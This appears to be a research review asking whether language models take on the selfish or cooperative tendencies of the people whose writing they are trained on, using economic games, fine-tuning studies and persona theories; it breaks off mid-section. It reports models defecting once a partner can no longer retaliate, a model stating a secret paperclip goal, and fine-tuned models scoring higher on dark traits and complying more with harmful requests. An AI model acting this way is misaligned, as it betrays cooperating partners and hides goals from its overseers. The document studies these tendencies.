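# Whether language models absorb the selfish or cooperative tendencies of the people whose online writing they are trained on

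## The question, the stages of training and the games used to test it

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Its developers train it on a vast body of human writing, much of it from the public web, which contains plenty of haggling, score-settling and advice on getting the better of other people. Researchers disagree about whether learning from such writing makes a model behave selfishly. Here, a model behaves selfishly if, given a choice with known consequences, it takes more for itself and leaves others with less.

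Researchers test the idea with economic games borrowed from the study of human behaviour. An economic game is a short decision task with stated payoffs that measures how much of its own gain a player gives up for others. The usual score is the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which a player takes the option that benefits the other player or the group. One score in one game is weak evidence because the question is about a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way across tasks and wordings.

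### How a model is made, and where online discussion comes in

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word, in a huge corpus. For a document made of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃, …, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Each term is close to zero when that probability is high and grows as it falls. The sum doesn't depend on whether the text is kind or selfish, so if a man on a used-car forum writes that he never mentions the rust unless the buyer asks, the model scores better if it gave his words a high probability.

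Pretraining produces a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. A base model given the opening of a rant will continue the rant. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, often in three stages. First, developers train the model to imitate example answers. Next, they train it on pairs of answers, one better than the other, to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Finally, the model writes its own answers, a checking program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Imitating example answers is a form of fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of text. Experimenters also fine-tune finished models to change one thing and observe the effect.

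Few developers publish what data they use in these stages. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the makeup of its models' training data by percentage. The pretraining mix held 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1 percent came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Academic PDFs supplied 13.6 percent, computer code 6.9 percent, and Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks together only 0.04 percent. A further 100 billion tokens followed in midtraining, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as a phase between pretraining and post-training that uses more specialised data than pretraining and more data than post-training.

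Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, built a classifier to sort a cleaned 200-billion-token corpus from Common Crawl by format. About a third of the corpus was in formats where ordinary people talk: personal blogs (22.9 percent), comment sections and discussion forums (8.3 percent), user reviews (1.9 percent), and question-and-answer forums (0.8 percent). The categories don't record motive, so the self-interested share could be far smaller than a third.

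The share of training text that comes from comment sections and forums also depends on the filter developers use to pick out good pages. Wettig and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu, a filter that favours educational pages, cuts this share from 8.3 percent to 4.4 percent. A filter from the DCLM project, which favours text that resembles chatbot conversations, raises it to 12.4 percent. Olmo 3's filter follows the DCLM method, and its examples of good writing include ELI5, a collection of answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

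Forum discussions appear again in Olmo 3's midtraining data. Ettinger and colleagues took threads from academically relevant parts of Reddit and had another model rewrite them as multiple-choice questions, which make up 5.9 percent of that stage. This probably keeps the facts but loses most of the voice. Other developers pay for access to the posts themselves. Fortune (2024) reported that Google had signed a $60 million agreement to train models on Reddit's content, and that OpenAI had also reached a deal. This trade has not grown as investors hoped. According to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026), Reddit's shares had their worst fall ever in August 2026 after the company announced no new licensing agreements.

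### Three kinds of selfish text

The phrase "selfish text" covers three things that may affect a model differently. Text about renting out a flat with a failing boiler can illustrate all three.

Authored text is writing by selfish people. For example, a landlord posts on a forum, "Never mention the boiler before they sign. After that it's their problem." He is giving what he considers sensible advice, not discussing selfishness.

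Descriptive text is writing about selfish people, and its author may be fair-minded or openly disapproving. For example, a newspaper might report, "Most landlords in the survey admitted hiding faults from new tenants."

Demonstration text is a worked example of a selfish choice, describing a situation and then the act: "You are letting a flat and the boiler is failing. A tenant asks about the heating. You reply that it has never given any trouble."

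Each kind of text could change a model differently. Authored text trains the model to produce a selfish person's words. Descriptive text changes how the model predicts other people will behave. A model that predicts dishonest partners may hold back money as a precaution rather than out of selfishness, but its game score would look selfish. Demonstration text trains the model's choices directly. Real pages mix these kinds, and a single forum thread can contain a boast, a complaint about other people's greed and a set of instructions. An experiment that uses only one kind doesn't show what effect the others have.

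### The games

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money, such as $10, and decides how much to give a second player, who can't refuse the split. A player who cares only about money gives nothing, so a gift measures generosity fairly directly. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the split the first player proposes, and then both get nothing. A second player who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to punish an unfair offer. A first player who offers $5 may be generous or may only fear a refusal.

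In the version of the trust game that Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) gave to language models in *Social Priors*, the sender starts with $10, the amount sent triples, and the receiver may return any part of it. If the sender passes on $4, the receiver gets $12. If the receiver then returns $5, the sender finishes with $11 and the receiver with $7. A receiver who cares only about money returns nothing, and a sender who foresees this sends nothing, so the amount sent depends on both the sender's goodwill and how much the sender expects back. To separate the two, Kumar and colleagues also ran a dictator game in which the transfer still triples but the receiver can't return anything.

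In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing what the other will do. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the outcomes are these:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore earns more by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both players look after only themselves, they earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

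Game theorists label the payoffs T for temptation, R for reward, P for punishment and S for the sucker's payoff, and any game with T > R > P > S has this structure. When players meet repeatedly, researchers add the condition 2R > T + S (here, 6 > 5), so that a pair earns more by cooperating throughout than by taking turns exploiting each other.

The public goods game creates the same dilemma for a group. In a game with four players, each starts with $10 and can put any amount into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all four. Each dollar contributed becomes $2 and returns 50 cents to every player, so the giver loses 50 cents while the other three gain $1.50 between them. If all four contribute everything, the pot grows from $40 to $80 and each leaves with $20. If one player keeps her $10 while the others contribute all of theirs, the pot grows from $30 to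 $60 and everyone receives $15, so she leaves with $25 and the others with $15. If all four keep their money, each leaves with the original $10.

In a common-pool resource game, players take from a shared resource that already exists. Kumar and colleagues used a fishery in which five players share a lake of 100 tons of fish for twelve months. Each month the players choose their catches in private, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If each player takes 10 tons a month, 50 remain and grow back to 100, and each player catches 120 tons over the year. If each takes 20, the lake is empty in the first month. A single greedy player depletes it more slowly. If one player takes 30 tons while the other four take 10 each, 30 tons remain and grow only to 60. The group can then catch only 30 tons a month in total, rather than 50, without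 shrinking the stock further.

### Playing a selfish part

A model trained on millions of forum posts should be able to imitate a selfish person, since its training included predicting what such people write. Being able to imitate selfishness is different from playing selfishly without being asked, and an early experiment on a now old model illustrates the difference.

Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a role before each game. The selfish roles included a "shrewd businessperson" and a "calculating politician", and the altruistic ones a "selfless philanthropist". Other roles were cooperative or competitive, and a control group got either a neutral line, such as one calling the model a helpful assistant, or no role. Random changes in presentation, such as capital letters or a different order of options, produced 450 simulated participants.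 These played a dictator game once and a six-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of $7, $5, $3 and $0. Each partner in the prisoner's dilemma followed a fixed script. It always cooperated, always defected, or copied the model's previous move after opening with either cooperation or defection.

Phelps and Russell report average cooperation on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full). In the dictator game, the score reflects the size of the gift.

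| Role | Dictator game | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Selfish | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Control | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Cooperative | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Altruistic | 0.44 | 0.67 |

In the dictator game, the role almost entirely determined behavior. The gap between roles was narrower in the prisoner's dilemma, which may be partly because of the payoffs. Against a partner that opens with cooperation and then copies the player's last move, defecting in all six rounds earns $22 and cooperating in all six earns $30. Cooperating five times and then defecting earns $32, the highest possible total. A perfectly selfish player who had worked out the partner's rule would therefore cooperate in five of the six rounds, so a high cooperation rate in a repeated game is poor evidence of unselfishness.

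The instructions matter more, because they told the model to make decisions "consistent with the role outlined earlier". The low scores of the selfish roles therefore show that it could follow a character description, which is what Phelps and Russell had set out to learn. The dictator game's instructions also stated for every role that the goal was to earn money for oneself, so even the control group's 0.18 does not show how the model would play without being told to make money. Phelps and Russell doubt that the model has any underlying character. They write that there is "no intrinsic simulacrum", only a range of characters that a prompt can call up.

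The experiment used three versions of GPT-3.5, from March, June and November 2023. With the November version, the altruistic roles kept cooperating at a rate of about 0.75 or more against partners that defected. With the two earlier versions, they cooperated less when the partner was uncooperative. Since behaviour changed even between these versions, the results are a poor guide to any model in use in late 2026.

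### What an experiment on training text needs

Phelps and Russell varied the prompt but not the training. To find out what training text does, researchers have to vary the text and look for behavioural transfer, a change in what a model does on new tasks caused by the conduct or motives shown in its training text. The most direct test would be to pretrain a new model on each version of the corpus, but this is prohibitively expensive. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of one mid-sized model at about $2.75 million, so three runs on each of four corpora would cost about $33 million.

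Fine-tuning a finished model is far cheaper than training one from scratch, but the chosen text arrives late and all at once, and its dose (the share of the training text that has the feature under test) can reach 100 percent. The same text might have a different effect if it were scattered thinly through trillions of tokens. Experimenters can partly address this by diluting the chosen text with ordinary web pages and repeating the test at several doses.

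The study by Kumar and colleagues is a good template for the rest of the design. They used synthetic-document fine-tuning, which trains a model on machine-written articles, posts and reports that all assume some claim, to make the model believe it. The claim they used was about why people use AI assistants, so their study tested descriptive text.

Their documents formed matched corpora, sets of training text that are alike in topic, form and length and differ only in the feature under test. They started from 1,625 scenarios and produced four versions of each document, with 12,358 training documents in every corpus. In one version, for example, researchers might use AI to review a field for the public's benefit. In the other three, they build their own careers honestly, simply finish the review, or leave out contrary evidence to mislead funders. Without this matching, a selfish corpus might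 also contain angrier writing or more discussion of money than the corpus it was compared with, and either difference could change the scores.

The original model, with no further training, has to play the same games. Suppose a model trained on kind text sends $6 in the trust game and one trained on selfish text sends $4. If the original model sends $3, both sets of text made it more generous, but comparing only the two trained models could suggest that the selfish text made it less generous.

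Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original cannot isolate the effect of the selfish content, because fine-tuning on any articles may weaken some of the habits the model learned in post-training. Another copy of the model therefore needs the same amount of training on neutral text. Kumar and colleagues used two such controls, the corpus about people who only want the task done and a set of ordinary web text.

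Two training runs on identical documents can, by chance, produce models that play somewhat differently, so a difference between corpora means little unless it is larger than the difference between runs. Kumar and colleagues trained three copies per corpus and repeated the experiment on a second model. The three copies for each corpus learned from the same documents, however, so the variation between them doesn't reflect any chance effects of how those documents were worded.

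The training text must not include the games used in the test. If it contains dictator games in which the player keeps everything, a model that gives little in the test may only be repeating what was in that text. An experimenter can search a fine-tuning corpus for such passages and delete them. Pretraining data is harder to clean because textbooks and web pages have explained the prisoner's dilemma for decades, and a model has almost certainly been trained on some of those explanations before any experiment begins.

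Researchers disagree about what such experiments will find. Some expect a model to take on the tendencies of the people whose writing it learned to predict, so that training on selfish text makes it act selfishly. Others think post-training determines how an assistant behaves, whatever the base model absorbed. The most sceptical think that the games don't measure a disposition at all, and that a model's moves reflect its familiarity with the wording of a well-known puzzle.

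## The view that models take on the tendencies of their authors

Knowing what a writer wants makes it easier to predict how a forum post will continue. Suppose a landlord with a faulty boiler writes, "Signing tomorrow and she's just asked about the boiler." If he hopes to hide the fault, he will probably go on to ask how to dodge the question, but if he wants to stay on good terms with his tenants, he might give the date the plumber is coming. Pretraining favours whatever improves prediction, so it should teach a model to notice clues about a writer's motives along with grammar and facts. If many of the writers in the corpus are selfish, the model should often write as they do when the prompt doesn't suggest a different kind of writer.

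### How prediction becomes imitation

An early and careful version of this argument comes from Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*. Andreas describes the production of a corpus in three steps. A writer with beliefs B and desires D comes from some population, forms an intention I that fits them, and produces a piece of text U. The probability of any given text is then

p(U) = Σ p(U | I) · p(I | B, D) · p(B, D),

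where the sum runs over every combination of beliefs, desires and intentions. Training shows the model only U. But the opening of a document carries information about B and D, and a model that makes use of this information will predict the rest better than one that doesn't.

Suppose selfish people wrote a fifth of a corpus. After an opening that doesn't indicate whether its writer is selfish, a model that had learned the corpus perfectly would give a selfish person's continuation a weight of 20 percent. If the opening instead contains a sentence that selfish writers produce ten times as often as others do, the weight rises to (0.2 × 10) / (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1), or about 71 percent.

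If selfish people wrote a fifth of a model's training text, the model would write as a selfish person in about one run out of five and as someone else in the rest, rather than being mildly selfish in every run. One sentence in the prompt that reveals the writer's character could change those odds completely. Because the fifth is a share of text and not of people, someone who posts every day influences the model more than a hundred people who never post.

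Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 documents of ten statements each, none labelled by author type. When the model wrote new documents, 31 percent were consistent with the first type of author, 33 percent with the second, and 36 percent were consistent only with the third. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98 percent accuracy from the model's internal numbers halfway through a document. Setting those numbers to the average for the first type made the model write as that type 89 percent of the time.

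The model thus reproduced the mix of its authors, as the view predicts, but real writers do more than list beliefs. Andreas also discusses a more realistic experiment from 2017, in which Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. One number inside the model came to track whether a reviewer liked the product, and setting it high or low made the model write favourable or unfavourable reviews. This gives the view some support but doesn't settle much, because wanting to take advantage of a tenant is a more complicated state of mind than disliking a product.

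A model trained on the encyclopedia can act like any of the encyclopedia's authors, given the right opening text, but Andreas does not conclude that the model itself has their desires. The model contradicts itself from one document to the next, and Andreas says that it is clearly not, as a whole, an agent with something to communicate.

### From many writers to one character

A writer known as janus developed a similar idea in a 2022 essay that called language models simulators. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators*, a blog post about the essay, retells its story of a user who asked a model a question and got a poor answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. On janus's account, the model had at first only continued a text in which someone asks a question, and such texts often contain poor answers. By the same reasoning, a model's score in a game would depend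 on whose writing the prompt resembles, as it did when Phelps and Russell assigned roles to GPT-3.5.

However, people mostly use finished assistants, which sound much the same from one conversation to the next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) tries to explain how training on many writers produces a single character. Marks and colleagues work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they credit the basic idea to Andreas, janus and others. They hold that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, because predicting a forum discussion means simulating the people in it, "including their goals, writing styles, personality traits, dispositions". Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant.

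Some of the evidence Marks and colleagues cite comes from inside the models. Researchers have found a direction in a model's internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base model before any post-training, where it seems to mark helpful, professional kinds of people. Other evidence comes from odd things models have written. When a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about its secret goal, it wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a common goal of dangerous machines in stories about AI. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that anything in post-training encouraged that goal.

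The paperclips suggest how selfish writing could affect a finished assistant. If post-training doesn't determine a trait, the model may adopt it from characters in the pretraining text. Developers train assistants to be polite and accurate, but perhaps few of their examples show how an assistant should divide $10 with a stranger.

The persona account weakens the prediction that a more selfish corpus makes a more selfish model. If post-training selects a character close to a conscientious professional, more text by selfish authors adds to the characters available without changing which one the model plays. The share of selfish text should then matter most for base models and for situations that post-training did not cover. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

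Personality test results from earlier and recent models are compatible with this view. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such tests, reports that early models such as GPT-3 often had raised scores on the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). The review attributes those scores to uncurated pretraining text. Recent models score high on agreeableness. But developers changed model size, filtering and post-training over the same years, so the comparison can't show that the text was responsible.

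### What base models have learned about people's choices

If pretraining teaches a model how different people behave, a base model should be able to reproduce their choices in games. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with base models, which it describes as a "mixture of voices". The researchers gave each model long life stories of imaginary Americans, then had it play dictator and trust games as those people, with partners from their own political party or the other one.

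In one of the human studies they tried to reproduce, Democrats playing the dictator game gave $0.66 more to a fellow Democrat than to a Republican, and Republicans favoured their own side by $0.65. When given the life stories, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B produced gaps of $0.72 for Democrats and $0.73 for Republicans. With only a list of answers to questions such as age, income and party, its gaps were $1.66 and $0.26. The match was looser elsewhere. In a later dictator study, Republicans favoured their own side by $2.33, while the model's gap was $1.87.

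So the base model has learned something about how loyalty affects generosity, and a detailed enough story can bring it out. But Moon and colleagues always told the model who to be, and they measured its favouritism between two partners. The author view is about how generous the model is by default, when the prompt describes nobody, and they did not measure that.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with post-trained versions of the same models. They used 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and two repeated games, one of them the prisoner's dilemma. They measured how closely the probabilities each model gave to the options followed what people had done. The base model did better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Telling the models to take a selfish point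 of view, which they tried in two kinds of game, made little difference, and the base models still did better in 100 of 106 comparisons.

The result reversed in games that people played only once, where post-trained models were the better predictors about four times as often as base models. Shapira and colleagues think that post-training pulls a model's predictions towards conduct that people approve of. Such predictions are accurate enough in a simple one-off game, but over many rounds people bluff, bear grudges and take revenge, and the base models had evidently learned some of this from text.

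Shapira and colleagues stress that predicting a player is different from playing. A finished assistant may predict that a stranger will cheat and still not cheat itself. The difference is smaller for a base model, because it plays only by predicting what the player in the text does next.

### Further training on Twitter posts

Neither of these studies changed the training text, but Xing, Hong and colleagues did in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (October 2025). To find out whether trivial, attention-grabbing posts damage a model, they drew their material from a million public posts that people had written on Twitter, now X, between 2021 and 2023.

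They defined junk in two ways. By the first definition, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and none of these responses. For the second, which was based on quality, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini marked posts as junk if they had superficial topics, such as conspiracy theories, or an attention-seeking style, such as clickbait. Its labels agreed with those of three graduate students 76 percent of the time.

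Xing and colleagues trained four finished models on these posts: Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct and three Qwen models with between 0.5 and 7 billion internal numbers. The training used the same next-token objective as pretraining. Because it might have spoiled the models' ability to answer questions, they then fine-tuned each one on 5,000 ordinary instructions and answers. Across the four models, short popular posts raised all three dark traits compared with the control posts. They report these scores, out of 100, for Llama 3:

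| Trait | No posts | Long, ignored posts (control) | Short, popular posts (junk) | Better-quality posts (control) | Low-quality posts (junk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 25.8 | 46.1 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 | 24.2 | 20.9 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 23.7 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 26.1 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 | 70.6 | 82.0 |

Compared with the long, ignored posts, the short, popular ones raised the model's psychopathy score by 36 points, narcissism by 25 and Machiavellianism by 9, and lowered agreeableness by 11. Low-quality posts raised psychopathy by 20 points and also raised agreeableness, but slightly lowered narcissism and Machiavellianism.

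Training on the control data, which consisted of long posts that nobody liked or answered, raised the psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7. That is slightly more than the increase from control to junk, so much of the change may come from training a finished assistant on tweets of any kind.

The scores also did not rise steadily with the dose. The psychopathy score was 29.4, below the control, when half the posts were short and popular, and 74.1 when 80 percent were. With low-quality posts, it was 9.3 at 80 percent and 46.1 at 100 percent. Because the scores vary this much, the measure is probably quite noisy.

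Xing and colleagues also tried to repair the Llama model that had learned from the short, popular posts. They increased the number of instruction examples from 5,000 to 50,000, which held 4.8 times as many tokens as the posts. Separately, they tried more pretraining on ordinary web text. The instruction examples helped more, but the best repaired models still scored below the original by 17.3 percentage points on science questions, 9 on tasks with long texts and 17.4 on a test of harmful requests. None of these tests measures personality, so they don't show whether the three dark traits faded. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which varied the data from an earlier stage of training, found that post-training removed most of the effect on the same dark traits.

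The trait scores come from TRAIT, a multiple-choice test between a questionnaire and a test of conduct. GPT-4 turned statements from human personality questionnaires into detailed situations in which the model chooses what to do. This is better than asking a model whether it is a caring person. But the answer doesn't affect any other player, and the model gives up nothing by choosing the kind one, so a model could score high on psychopathy and still split $10 evenly with another player.

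A more basic problem is that Xing and colleagues did not select posts for selfishness. A popular short post may be a joke, a football score or an appeal for a lost dog. The two sets of posts also differ greatly in length by design, so they are not matched. When Xing and colleagues sorted posts only by length, the model trained on short posts complied with harmful requests 28.6 percentage points more often than the one trained on long posts. Sorting only by popularity produced a difference of 6.4 points. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary social-media text can shift a model's answers about how it would treat people, but not that the model copied the writers' motives.

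### The missing test on selfish forums

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether models take on their authors' tendencies by training a model on real posts from competitive or self-interested communities and then having it play economic games. The closest experiments used hostile writing.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), a study of toxic language, researchers pretrained base models on corpora with 0 to 25 percent of their text from 4chan, an anonymous message board known for abuse. Unusually, this text was included from the start of training. It did little harm to the models' general ability. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 31.2 percent with no 4chan text and 32.8 percent when it made up a fifth of the corpus. But guessing would score 25 percent, so these were weak models that might not have been able to follow the rules of a trust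 game.

In an experiment reported in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on about 24,000 replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The replies were both persuasive and toxic, and the researchers measured how far the model's own replies then amounted to harassment. They also tried adding a request for a mean reply to the training prompts. With four of the five wordings, the model was later less abusive than under the comparison method. This fits Marks and colleagues' account that a requested insult is weaker evidence of a nasty character than an unprompted one.

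Hostility is a poor measure of selfishness, since many rude people are generous and selfish people can be polite. Researchers could test more directly whether models absorb selfishness by building matched corpora from the posts of people who resell used cars for profit and people who help strangers repair them, training copies of a base model on each, and measuring cooperation rates before and after post-training. Matching the corpora would probably take most of the effort, because people with different motives also tend to write about different things.

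### Models that cooperate more than people do

The main objection to the author view is that many models are more cooperative than the people they supposedly imitate. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, October 2026) compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in an earlier study. People with a fixed partner cooperated 56.1 percent of the time. Those whose partners kept changing had less to gain from building trust, and they cooperated 28.5 percent of the time.

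Gao and Raffo used the same payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 points. As in the human study, they presented the two options only as the colours blue and yellow and never named the game in the prompt. They told the model to choose only to maximise its own total points.

Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions. Gemma 7B cooperated 93 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 88 percent with changing ones, and Falcon 7B stayed above 87 percent in both. Llama 3.1 8B was less consistent but still more cooperative than people overall. Only Phi Mini cooperated less than people did with a fixed partner, at 28.0 percent, half the human rate. With changing partners it cooperated 50.0 percent of the time, and all five models cooperated more than people did.

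The comparison is weaker evidence against this view than it looks, because the models had more cooperative partners. Qwen finished with 300 points, which a player who always cooperates can reach only if the partner also cooperates in all 100 rounds. People in the human study played against other people, who often defected. A player who treated its partner as it was treated would look generous in Qwen's position and mean in theirs. Even a selfish player would mostly cooperate with a partner who responds in kind, as in Phelps and Russell's repeated game.

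Excess cooperation may not extend to every game either. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used a game in which players decide, at up to six points, whether to pass or to stop and take 75 percent of a shared resource, leaving 25 percent for the other player. Behaviour varied considerably between models, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was clearly more cooperative than the rest. GPT-5.1 always passed if the game would end in an even split when nobody took, but if both players would then get nothing, it became much more likely to take in the second half of the game.

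Still, Qwen's perfect record is hard to reconcile with the idea that models copy the average person by default. Defenders of the author view can reply that models learn from what people write, and that people may write more cooperatively than they act. Someone who returns a lost wallet is probably more likely to post about it than someone who keeps the cash. Parents, teachers and advice columnists recommend fairness in print whatever they do in private. A model that faithfully imitated this writing would then be kinder than the people who wrote it, and the people who matter for training would be the minority who are openly selfish in writing.

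*Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, November 2026), a paper on using language models to simulate societies, supports part of this reply. It traces the excess cooperation to pretraining rather than to the later training that makes models helpful, and suggests that models lean towards cooperation because the text they learn from endorses it as a norm. It adds that a text predictor has nothing at stake, because it only describes what a cooperative person would do and doesn't run that person's risk of being cheated. For the claim about pretraining, the paper relies on another team's finding that one base model, playing one game, leaned more strongly towards cooperation than its post-trained version.

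The experiment by Downes and colleagues can't confirm the claim. They had 540 agents, run on three post-trained models, draw supplies from a common stock in groups of four. In one version, each agent had to take an average of at least 13.75 units per period to survive. Between 22 and 32 percent of the agents in that version, depending on the model, took too little and went bankrupt. As Downes and colleagues acknowledge, the program filled every request, so nothing one agent took could hurt another. The apparent self-sacrifice may only have been the agents following the story in the prompt, in which sharing a limited stock calls for restraint.

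The experiment by Downes and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that a model is a mixture of its authors. In an earlier public goods experiment, about 30 percent of people were free riders, who contributed nothing regardless of what others did. Downes and colleagues asked their agents how much they would take at each level of withdrawal by others, and none chose the maximum at every level. The human figure comes from a different game, but a model that behaved like a randomly chosen writer on each run should have produced at least a few free riders. Their absence makes more sense if post-training has selected a single character, as Marks and colleagues propose. Running the same experiment on base models would help test this explanation, since they should still produce some free riders.

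Shapira and colleagues found that base models can predict a good deal about how people really behave, but this is compatible with the reply that people write more kindly than they act. The researchers measured correlation, which ignores a constant error. If people cooperate at rates of 20, 40 and 60 percent in three situations and a model predicts 60, 80 and 100 percent, the correlation is perfect, even though each prediction is 40 points too high. A base model could have learned from text when people retaliate and still overestimate how often they cooperate.

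To test the reply properly, researchers would need both the writing and the conduct of the same people. They could recruit regular forum users, have them play for real money, and ask them separately how a decent person ought to play. With permission, they could then fine-tune separate copies of a base model on the past posts of the users who kept the most, the past posts of those who gave the most, and neutral text. If people write more cooperatively than they act, the copies trained on users' posts should play more like the decent person those users described than like the users themselves. If the copies trained on the two groups' posts played alike, the models would have picked up little of the users' selfishness from their writing.

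In Oliveira et al. (2025), AI agents that were not language models learned how altruistic to be from the way two cultural groups played an online game. The agents learned this through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what a player values from their moves. A language model trained on the same people's posts and an agent trained on their moves could both play the game, and the difference in how they played would show how much kinder people are in writing than in play.

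## The view that later training decides how selfish a model is

Models from different companies differ greatly in how generously they play, even though the companies probably train them on many of the same web pages, since anyone can download Common Crawl. This has persuaded some researchers that the difference arises after pretraining. On this view, a base model has learned from human writing how both greedy and generous people act, and post-training determines which of them the finished assistant resembles.

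### Twenty-five models in the same games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, ten of which measured cooperation. The options were labelled with arbitrary letters such as J and F, so a word like "cooperate" couldn't sway the choice. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave the number of rounds in advance.

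The models scored similarly in games that mainly tested skill. In games where two players gain by making matching choices, for example, they scored between 0.62 and 0.85 out of 1. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma cooperate about 37 percent of the time.

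Cooperation also changed between generations of models from the same developer. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5 percent and GPT-5 Mini 6.3 percent. Google's models became more cooperative, going from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Changes in what people write online are unlikely to explain these shifts, which were large, happened within a few years and went in opposite directions at the two companies.

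These trends don't hold across all of each company's models. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 35.7 percent of the time, down from 56.2 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Affonso describes OpenAI's fall as 33-fold, but that figure compares GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. The fall between the two Mini models is eightfold.

Models that cooperated fairly often could still differ from one another at the end of a game, when a partner can no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9 percent of the time in the tenth and last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1 percent of the time in round nine but never in round ten, as a selfish player would if it had been cooperating only to keep its partner's goodwill. Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not have applied the reasoning that leads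 to defection.

Affonso attributes the differences in cooperation mainly to the developers' alignment procedures, the parts of post-training meant to make a model behave well. But Affonso did not vary the models' training and concedes that the cause "cannot be identified from observational data". Most developers don't publish their pretraining data, and a new generation of models may differ from the last in corpus and size as well as post-training. Wettig and colleagues found that the choice of filter alone can nearly triple the share of comment sections and forums in a corpus.

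The models also did not all face the same partners. Sixteen models, most of them cheaper, played both one another and scripted opponents, while nine more capable models played only scripted opponents, once per pairing. Claude Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated before 72 percent of its decisions, and GPT-5 Nano's before 31 percent, though each model's own play would have influenced those figures. The difference in partners can't explain the whole gap in cooperation, because after a partner cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1 percent.

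### One model at three stages

Comparing a base model with assistants made from it avoids most of these problems, because they share the same pretraining. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven families of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. It tested each family's base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, and a later version trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds in seven social dilemmas, games in which each player's own interest conflicts with the group's. The prompt gave a 99 percent chance of another round and set long-run points as the goal.

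Each player saw the last two rounds in half of the repeated games and the last forty in the other half. Liu and colleagues averaged the results over the six games with two possible actions. Seeing forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in the base models, by 8.1 points after training on example answers, and by 10.9 points after training on preferences or rewards. Cooperation fell in all seven model families at both later stages, but in only two of the seven base models.

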